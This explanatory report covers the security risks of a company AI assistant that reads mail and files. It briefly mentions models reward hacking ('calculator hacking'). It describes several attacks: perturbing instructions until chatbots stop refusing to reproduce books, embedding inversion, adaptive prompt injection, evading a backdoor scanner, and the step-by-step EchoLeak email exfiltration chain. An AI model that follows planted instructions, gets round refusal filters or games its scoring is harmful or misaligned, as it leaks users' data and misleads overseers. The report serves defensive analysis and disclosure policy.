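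In one test, OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, was given 50 tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages to continue. Half the passages were from before its training cutoff and half from after. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages, but based on the newer ones, about 1.84% would match without any memorisation. So roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks were false alarms. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%.

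Some books are far more exposed. A comparison with newer books by the same authors showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorised text is still impractical to extract, because the model is very unlikely to produce it, though more likely than it is to produce unseen text. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Some other memorised passages have a probability of about $10^{-21}$. At a thousand attempts a second, an attacker would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of producing one. The attacker would also need the 50 tokens that come before each passage.

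Commercial chatbots have safeguards against repeating books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers randomly changed letters, capitals and word order in the instruction until a version worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

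| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. All four developers have since released newer models. Most runs with other books recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier. Here too, an attacker could gain by trying again.

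### Does this apply to private data?

A famous novel appears on the web in many copies and quotations, while a company's email may appear only once in its training data. The evidence is more mixed for personal data than for books.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 prompts made of blank email headers. The model produced 374 real email addresses from its training data, which included the published emails of the energy company Enron. They found that larger models leaked more, and that data leaked more when it appeared more often in training.

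Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks are good guesses rather than memorized data. They gave older multilingual models the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Nearly all of these successes came from prompts that already contained most of the answer, such as a person's name and employer, or a fax number one digit different from the phone number. Without such clues, the success rate was close to zero.

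Guessing can't easily explain the Enron addresses, because blank headers contain no names to guess from. Repetition may explain them, because the same people's addresses recur throughout an email archive. But repetition doesn't always lead to memorisation. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models memorised personal data in document headers, some of the most frequent text in one dataset, only when the training steps were about ten times larger. It also found that fine-tuning made models with under 4 billion weights leak more personal data, but did not consistently do so for models with 8 to 12 billion. The company can't conclude from this that its model is safe, but it has the emails, so it can test the model.

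### Was this record in the data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model on the records of its HIV patients, confirming that one man's record was among them would reveal his diagnosis.

In LiRA, one of the most powerful methods, the attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a large dataset, so that any given record is in the training data of about half of them. The attacker then measures each model's error on the record and checks whether the target model's error looks more like the errors of the models trained on that record or those of the other models.

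*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion weights each. The attack's score was how often it ranked a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. When the models saw each record once, as is common in large training runs, the best score was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553. For one small model, training twice on half as much data raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. Companies often fine-tune a model on the same examples several times, so fine-tuning data may be at higher risk.

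Few attackers could afford to train even one reference model as large as the leading models. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the records exposed to membership inference and those exposed to extraction, so a developer can't use a test for one to rule out the other.

Membership inference takes much less work against a retrieval index. In one attack that Makhlouf and colleagues reproduced, the attacker asks about the first part of a document and compares the answer with the rest. A close match suggests the document is in the index. A competitor with access to a company's assistant could use this to check whether the company had received a certain tender.

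### Limiting what one record can reveal

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on such leaks. A randomised procedure $M$, such as a training program, is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

Nobody can then learn much about one record from the result, because the result would be nearly as likely without it. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was used, seeing the result can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can become at most 52.5% sure, and with $\varepsilon = 2$, at most 88%. In practice, training methods also add a tiny probability, $\delta$, to the right-hand side.

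The procedure does this by adding noise, which reduces accuracy. Say a company wants to publish its average salary, and every salary is between zero and $200,000. With 100 employees, changing one salary can move the average by up to $2,000. The standard method then adds noise with an average size of $2,000/\varepsilon$, which is $20,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. With 10,000 employees, the noise would be only $200. To train a model this way, a developer caps how much each example can change the weights and adds noise to every update.

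In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 2$. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but judged that private training currently produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers each training sequence of 1,024 tokens separately. If the same secret appears in five sequences, the factor can grow from $e^2$, about 7, to $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Differential privacy also can't protect a retrieval index from the people who search it, since an index is useful only if it reveals what individual documents contain.

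### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, so a company might think it safe to keep its documents at home and store only the embeddings with an outside provider. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) showed that this can be a mistake. Its method, Vec2Text, works as follows:

1. The attacker runs millions of known texts through the embedding model and trains a second model to guess a text from its embedding.
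2. Given a stolen embedding, the second model makes a first guess.
3. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the stolen one.
4. A third model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the attacker repeats the last two steps.

The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and reported 94%, but only 8.1% with a different embedding model and texts of about 81 tokens. In its tests on leaked passwords, one version of the attack recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones.

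Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested newer commercial models on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general ones, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring capitals and spacing. With Mistral's model, they recovered 31.6% of the health prompts. Many of these prompts follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess, and real medical notes could be harder to recover. They did not measure how often they recovered names or numbers, which may be what a thief wants most.

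Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics chips. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that every reconstruction method it surveyed needs either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding model, so this requirement protects few companies. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) also works without training a separate attack for each embedding model.

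Rounding the numbers in an embedding more coarsely is a simple but partial defence against recovering the original text. Seputis and colleagues rounded them to 8 bits, which barely affected search quality. They scored how closely the recovered wording matched the original on a scale from 0 to 100. Rounding lowered the score from 59.1 to 19.0 on one set of documents, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on a set of short questions. Their attack was trained on unrounded embeddings, and one trained on rounded embeddings might do better.

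The chunks in a retrieval index are often several hundred tokens long, so an attacker would probably recover the gist of a contract from the embeddings alone, but not its exact wording. But the company's database stores each chunk's text next to its embedding, so an attacker who copies the whole database can read the text directly.

### Stolen tokens and an open database

Most thieves don't need these techniques. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Wiz said it held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it.

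A larger theft that year came through Drift, a website chatbot from Salesloft. Businesses gave Drift access tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's notice to clients, reports that intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole these tokens. In August they used them to copy data from hundreds of organisations. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that Google's analysts knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The analysts explained that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

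The internet company Cloudflare (2025) described its own case in detail. The intruder entered its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent several hours on 14 August studying how they were organised. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export. Cloudflare heard about the problem six days later. It searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens, which customers may have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

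The Record reported that other victims included the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. The damage extended beyond Salesforce. Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), warned customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

A calendar program with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thieves, who did not have to fool the chatbot. AI assistants raise this risk because they become more helpful with each account people connect.

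### Can one store be safer than many?

A company can afford better locks, monitoring and staff for one central store than for a hundred small ones. Suppose 100 offices each keep their own records, and each has a 5% chance of a theft this year. The expected loss is five offices' records. If one central store holds all the records and has a 2% chance of a theft, the expected loss falls to two offices' records. But a single theft would now take the records of all 100 offices.

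This comparison can leave out the risk from connected services, as the Drift breach shows. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers exploited no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, but customers had given another company access to their data. If the central store in the example has ten connected services, and each independently adds a 1% chance of a theft that takes everything, the total chance rises to about 11%. The expected loss is then about 11 offices' records, more than twice that of the scattered stores.

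Cloudflare responded by disconnecting every outside service from its Salesforce records, then reconnecting the services with new secrets that it replaces every week. If the thieves took Drift's tokens by June and could not get new ones, weekly replacement would have made the stolen tokens useless by August.

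## How do these properties make one another worse?

The company's assistant has a large store of data and follows instructions in hostile emails, so its risk is larger than you would expect if you assessed each property separately. The data does no harm by itself, and a model that follows such instructions can do little damage if it has nothing valuable to send.

### Multiplying and adding

When an attack needs two weaknesses, their effects multiply. If a hostile email has a 10% chance of getting past a filter, and the model has a 10% chance of following it, the attack works 1% of the time. If both chances double, it works 4% of the time. Risk is likelihood times loss, so increases in those multiply too.

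When separate routes lead to the same files, their risks roughly add up, but neither makes the other worse. If hostile emails have a 5% chance of exposing the files this year, and malicious packages independently have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one exposes them is 7.85%, slightly less than the sum. The model's opacity has little effect on the risk from malicious packages, since someone who installed the malicious version of LiteLLM would have lost their passwords even if they understood every weight in the model.

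### Triggers that nobody can find

A defender can look for a backdoor by trying inputs or by reading the weights, and misses it only if both fail. If the trigger is a phrase of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ possible phrases, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years. If the defender could learn one of the three tokens from the weights, but not its position, about $3 \times 10^{10}$ phrases would remain, and trying them at the same rate would take almost a year.

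The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses a model's weights to rank the whole vocabulary without running the model, and it sometimes ranks one of the trigger's tokens first. But an attacker who knows which layers the scanner reads can train only the other layers and fill the scanned ones with harmless changes. The scanner failed on all 16 models tested with this attack. In the eight where the harmless changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. A tester facing this attacker must again search $10^{15}$ phrases.

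Upstream dependencies make this worse because a company that downloads a model usually can't search the model's training data either. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* adds that the parts of an AI system depend on each other in ways no installation tool tracks. For example, a retrieval index works properly only with the embedding model that built it. If an update replaces that model, searches may return the wrong passages without any error message, and an opaque main model will write a fluent answer from them.

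### Rare failures at scale

If a model fails once in 10 million responses, a test of a million responses has a 90% chance of missing the failure. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was answering more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. At that volume, the same failure would happen about 200 times a day.

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can help with this if the test resembles real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to make the test as realistic as possible. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the bad responses. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate after release.

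The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The large errors came mostly from differences between the test set-up and the live service, including its tools. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So a model's failure rate can depend on software that somebody else runs and changes, and a developer who tests the model without that software may badly underestimate the rate.

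### What would a leak cost the company?

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Outsiders send the assistant 500 hostile messages in a year, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is 39%. The retrieval index has no access lists, so all 10,000 documents are within reach, and one success exposes them all:

$$\text{expected loss} = (1 - 0.999^{500}) \times 10{,}000 \approx 0.394 \times 10{,}000 \approx 3{,}940 \text{ documents}$$

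The company could accept mail from fewer outside senders, switch to a supplier with a more resistant model, or narrow the assistant's access to files. In the table, each change cuts one number to a fifth of its original value.

| Change | Hostile messages | Success rate | Documents in reach | Chance of a leak | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 39.4% | 3,936 |
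| Fewer outside senders | 100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.5% | 952 |
| Different supplier | 500 | 0.02% | 10,000 | 9.5% | 952 |
| Narrower file access | 500 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 39.4% | 787 |

Narrower file access helps most because the loss is proportional to the number of accessible documents, whereas the chance of a leak levels off as it approaches 100%. Its advantage grows under heavier attack. With 5,000 hostile messages, a leak is 99% likely, and cutting the messages to a fifth lowers the expected loss by only about a third, while cutting the accessible documents to a fifth still lowers it by four-fifths.

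The effects of these changes also multiply, so fewer senders and narrower access together reduce the expected loss to 190 documents, about a twentieth of the original. The company could narrow access much further, since the average employee is allowed to open only 400 of the 10,000 documents. If the index enforced those permissions, the expected loss would be 157 documents with no other change.

Switching to a supplier with a more resistant model may help little if an attacker can make many attempts. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, found that attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% against Claude Haiku 4.5. If attempts were independent, five would give an attacker a 93% chance of success against the first model and 36% against the second. With 500 attempts, success would be practically certain against both. Haiku 4.5 also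 completed only 52.6% of its tasks under attack, down from 75.0% without attacks, so hostile instructions can disrupt even a model that usually resists them.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The example assumes that each message has the same, independent chance of success, but real attackers revise messages that fail. If the company's assistant is built on a public model, they can also test messages on their own copy and send only the version that works, so limiting the number of messages achieves very little. The example also assumes that all documents are equally valuable and that nobody notices the attack while it is in progress.

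Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how much more often prompt injections succeed when an attacker learns from failed attempts. They tested agents built on seven models with injections, most of which they had found on real websites. Replayed unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. When an automated attacker revised each failed injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

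The formula for repeated independent tries gets these results wrong in both directions:

| Model | Success on the first try | Formula's prediction for 64 tries | Measured success after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |

Sonnet 5 did better than the formula predicts, probably because the attacker failed on many tasks no matter how many attempts were made. GPT-5.5 did much worse than predicted, which suggests that the attacker's revisions helped a lot. A company choosing a supplier by the first column would have picked the model that was easier to break.

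Switching supplier also offers only limited protection. On 27.73% of the tasks, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven models, although it had to develop separate injections for each. These figures are probably high for an attack on a stranger's system, because the automated attacker could study a record of the agent's actions in each failed run. Attacks that had to change something, rather than just alter the agent's answer, were harder and succeeded on only 7.90% of such tasks with Sonnet 5.

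### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles the company's assistant. It answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a single email from an outsider could make it leak that data. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the researchers' own account of the attack:

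1. An outsider sent an employee an email. Its instructions seemed to be meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter did not stop it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and placed the most sensitive information it could find in a link in its answer.
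4. The employee's browser loaded the link automatically, which sent the information to the outsider. Microsoft had controls to prevent this, but they had gaps.

The employee did not have to click on anything, or even open the email.

The attack needed every step to work, so the steps' probabilities multiply. At the second step, Ravia explains, an ordinary email would seldom be retrieved, so the researchers improved the odds by covering many subjects in one long message. The large input space helped the attacker at the first step, because hostile instructions can take too many forms for a filter's developers to collect examples of them all. Because the data was concentrated, the attacker could have taken anything that Copilot had retrieved for that employee. The gaps at the last step were in ordinary web software. This fits RAND's view that most real failures start in the "glue code" around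 a model, although here the glue code leaked only what the model had put into the link.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta", in a blog post of the same title, for the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped the theft.

According to Ravia, no setting would have prevented the attack, so customers could not have protected themselves. But dependence on one supplier also made the repair easy. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to do anything. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June.

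EchoLeak shows that the combination was dangerous in a widely used product, but there is no sign that criminals used it or that it caused losses. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft, which runs the service and was in the best position to know, said nobody had exploited it. Aim knew of no affected customers. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment from CISA, the US cyber security agency, that lists exploitation as "none".

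The same record contains two severity scores out of 10 for the flaw, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because Microsoft counted the damage as spreading beyond the vulnerable component and the database did not. Under standard scoring, an assessor has to choose one or the other, which is awkward for a flaw whose danger comes mostly from what the component is connected to.

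A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reported another flaw that let outsiders obtain data through Copilot. Microsoft had already fixed it and again knew of no exploitation. This one did require the user to do something.

### When varied outputs get in the attacker's way

These properties can also offset each other. An attack like EchoLeak needs the model to do several things correctly in a row. If there are four steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works only 41% of the time, so a model's unreliability hinders attackers as well as employees. Weaker models may be harder to attack for the same reason. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion weights followed injected instructions in 67% of attacks, compared with 86% for a related model with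 7 billion, possibly because the smaller model made more mistakes in carrying them out.

How much protection this gives depends on how much the outputs vary. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tested five AI systems that sort texts into categories, sending each system the same 100 attack requests three times. One system gave identical answers every time. The other four gave the same label all three times for between 89% and 99% of the requests, so an attack that worked once would usually have worked again. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, ShadowLeak, a relative of EchoLeak that took data from Gmail through ChatGPT's research agent, succeeded in all of its discoverers' repeated tests.

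Since an attacker can keep trying, an attack's unreliability helps the defender only if somebody notices the failures. If each try succeeds with probability $s$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of being noticed and ending the attack, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,d}$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with unlimited tries has a 9% chance of succeeding before being detected when the company notices one failed attempt in 100, and a 50% chance when it notices one in 1,000.

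## Is this a new kind of security problem?

Several of the incidents described so far involved familiar weaknesses: stolen access tokens, a malicious package and a database without a password. Others, such as an email that contains instructions for the software processing it, are harder to compare with earlier incidents. Experts disagree about whether AI systems need a new branch of security or more work within the existing field.

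### Inherent flaws or ordinary software?

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that attacks on AI differ fundamentally from other cyberattacks. Ordinary attacks exploit mistakes in code, which programmers can correct, while attacks on AI exploit the limits of machine learning itself. A model learns from a finite set of examples, but an attacker can invent endless variations that the examples don't cover. The attacker may not need a computer. In the study's main example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a self-driving car read it as a green light. The study concludes that existing security tools and policies cannot solve the problem.

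Dempsey (2021) argues in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that because AI models are software, their vulnerabilities are in key ways a subset of ordinary ones. He wants existing programmes for reporting and fixing flaws to cover AI by default. For now, he would also have their policies mention AI by name, because people might otherwise assume it was exempt.

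The two positions are compatible because the first is mostly about where the flaws come from and the second about who should deal with them. Each side also makes concessions to the other. The Harvard study's main proposal is a compliance programme modelled on the security rules for payment cards, which is a familiar kind of response. Dempsey accepts that there is no complete technical solution and that some uses may be too risky for AI.

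### The 2022 workshop

Dempsey also helped to organise the workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022. In their account of it, Musser and colleagues list four differences between AI vulnerabilities and traditional ones:

1. They arise during training, so they are hard to predict and test for.
2. Repair may mean retraining, which can be expensive and isn't always feasible.
3. They can be short-lived or local. If a company keeps training its model on new data, a flaw may disappear before anyone reports it, and an attack on one fine-tuned copy may fail on another.
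4. People often can't agree on what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be trying to fool it, or may just be out in the sun.

Musser and colleagues nevertheless do not think flaws in deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, are fundamentally different from other vulnerabilities, including those in older machine learning. For example, people have been trying to get past spam filters for decades. The participants thought existing procedures were probably broad enough to cover many AI vulnerabilities, and that the four differences did not justify a separate system.

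By contrast, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that adapting existing procedures to AI security is "doomed to fail". They propose an independent body to oversee reports of attacks on AI.

### Five comparisons

Each of the five properties has a counterpart in ordinary software.

| Property | Nearest counterpart | Difference in degree | Difference in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
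| Large input space | Programs that open large files | Small, since a file program can have more possible inputs | Nobody can state exactly what the right output is for every input |
| Opaque model | Programs sold without their source code | Analysis is slower and less certain | Engineers can't yet isolate and replace the faulty part |
| Random outputs | Timing faults | Tests need more runs | Removing the randomness leaves most of the flaws |
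| Upstream dependencies | Open-source packages | More components, many of them new | Training can't be repeated exactly to check for tampering |
| Concentrated data | Cloud databases | More kinds of data and more connections | Nobody can set access permissions on what a model has memorised |

Timing faults show why the last column matters. Suppose a bank account holds £100 and two requests to withdraw £80 each arrive at almost the same moment. If the program checks the balance for both before subtracting either, both withdrawals go through. The fault may appear only once in a million runs, so it is as hard to reproduce as a model's rare mistake. But once a programmer finds it, a lock that makes the second request wait will remove it completely. The lock works because the random timing was part of the fault, but a model with no randomness in its output can still follow instructions in a hostile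 email.

The first row is open to challenge because the difference comes partly from the task. Developers use machine learning largely for tasks that people can't specify. Nobody can write an exact definition of spam, for example, and programmers who wrote spam filters by hand had the same difficulty. The second row may change if researchers learn to find and replace the part of a model that causes a fault. Opaque models would then differ from compiled programs only in degree.

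All the differences in kind concern the model and its training. The rest of the company's assistant, including its wrapper, retrieval index, access tokens and servers, differs from older software only in degree. The Harvard study is therefore largely right about models, and Dempsey is largely right about most of the system around them.

### Confirming a reported flaw

The procedures for handling vulnerabilities are a practical way to test this disagreement. Suppose a researcher finds a hidden paragraph that makes the company's assistant mail out a contract in about 2% of runs, and believes the same paragraph also works on other assistants with the same base model.

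With ordinary software, the researcher could send the developer a file that crashes the program, and the developer could open it and see the crash. Here, the developer could run the same paragraph dozens of times and see nothing wrong. Bieringer and colleagues add that companies often keep their models and data secret as intellectual property, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw. The base model's publisher doesn't have the company's fine-tuned version or its documents, and the company can't tell how the publisher trained the base model.

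It is also unclear who is responsible for the flaw. The publisher can blame the company for giving the assistant a mail tool, but the company can reply that the publisher's model should not follow instructions in emails. Bieringer and colleagues list ownership of such flaws among the unsolved problems.

### Does the flaw get an identifier?

Security teams refer to known flaws by their numbers in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Approved organisations, often the product's supplier, assign the numbers. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) raised, as a "what if" question, the idea of giving such numbers to flaws in machine learning.

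The catalogue's current rules, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), forbid organisations to accept or reject a flaw solely because it involves AI. But other rules fit models poorly:

- An attack that gets past a detector is normally not a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern. An altered file that fools an AI malware detector would therefore usually get no number.
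- Two flaws should get separate numbers if each can be fixed independently. If 1,000 wordings of the hidden paragraph work, nobody knows in advance whether retraining on one will stop the others. When in doubt, the rules recommend a single number, which could leave one entry for prompt injection in that model that never closes.
- Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share a number. The rule doesn't settle whether 200 fine-tuned versions of one model, all with slightly different weights, count as sharing code.

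NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should rarely get CVE numbers. The company, which makes AI chips and software, points out that almost any model can be fooled or made to reveal training data, so an entry for one model would only repeat what is already known about models in general. It would instead assign the numbers to applications that expose models without adequate controls. It sees one possible exception, a deliberate backdoor, because that belongs to a particular file of weights that people can identify and avoid.

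NVIDIA compares a model to the database in an SQL injection attack, where the application is at fault for passing on a hostile query. But unlike SQL injection, prompt injection can't be fully fixed in the application, so an entry for the application may describe the symptom while the cause remains in the model.

In practice, the catalogue has mostly followed NVIDIA's approach. The October minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook by the programme's AI working group, which emphasised that most issues arise in applications. According to Zafran, a security vendor, the same group said early on that prompt injections that only evade detection generally should not get a CVE number, but those that cause a conventional security failure, such as exposing personal data, can.

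This works well when developers can change the application. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) records a prompt injection flaw that let attackers read private issues on GitLab, a platform for software projects. Later versions are not affected. An entry in GCVE (2026) assigns the same category to a flaw in Amazon's tools for AI agents and advises users to upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later. If the company sold its assistant to others, the hidden paragraph would probably get a number as a flaw in the assistant. A private assistant wouldn't qualify, because the rules advise against numbers for products that have never been publicly available.

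### How severe is it?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10 but has no field for how often an attack succeeds. It matters a great deal whether the hidden paragraph works in 2% of runs or in all of them. A single score for the base model would also be misleading, because the same flaw is far more dangerous in an assistant with an email tool than in one that only answers questions. *CORTEX*, a proposed method for scoring AI risks, also criticises CVSS for lacking AI-specific adjustments.

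Scores for known AI flaws vary accordingly, as EchoLeak's did. *The AI Factor*, by the security vendor Black Kite, gives a range of 7.8 to 9.6 for a prompt injection flaw in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot that could let an attacker take over a developer's machine.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for one kind of model flaw, jailbreaks that help people carry out cyber attacks. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, and depends on four questions:

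- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can attackers obtain it?

The first question makes the score change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in popular logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero. A CVSS base score doesn't fall just because attackers have found other tools.

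The draft scale wouldn't help with the hidden paragraph, because it measures how useful a model is to an attacker, not how much harm an attacker can do to the model's user. OWASP, a non-profit best known for web security, is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), one of that system's founding members worries that each laboratory will end up with its own scale.

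But scoring is also difficult for ordinary software, and AI makes existing weaknesses in CVSS more obvious. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has stopped basing repair deadlines for US federal agencies on CVSS and now uses a decision method that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

### Repair and disclosure

If the flaw were in the company's wrapper, the developers could fix it and release a new version. If it were in the base model, the publisher could retrain the model or add a filter, but either fix might stop only some of the 1,000 wordings. The CVE rules allow for incomplete fixes, since any remaining vulnerability can get a new number or keep the old one.

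Partial fixes make it harder to decide when to disclose a flaw. By convention, a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps the details private for a few months while the supplier prepares a fix. If the fix for a model is only partial, publishing the hidden paragraph may help attackers write a variant that still works, but keeping it secret indefinitely leaves the publisher's other customers unaware of the risk.

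Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe how badly this process works for jailbreaks. Both find jailbreaks themselves or lead people who do. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction require researchers to sign broad confidentiality agreements, which may prevent them from warning other developers whose models have the same flaw. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

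Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong solution for jailbreaks because they require long-term work by several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also point to Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks related to cyber attacks. Anyone can submit a report to it without a confidentiality agreement and can tell other affected developers. So developers can evidently choose to follow ordinary disclosure practice for model flaws.

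Researchers have since worked to connect AI flaws to the existing system. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), written on behalf of 34 authors, called for shared reporting infrastructure and protection for researchers. In July 2026, some of the same people released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that can send one report to every organisation affected. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that researchers often report a flaw shared by many models to only one company. At release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

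One recipient is CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT/CC is based, its experts will review the reports and arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and they can issue CVE numbers. This arrangement is close to what the 2022 workshop recommended. It weakens the claim that existing institutions cannot handle AI flaws at all, though it does not solve the problem of partial repairs.

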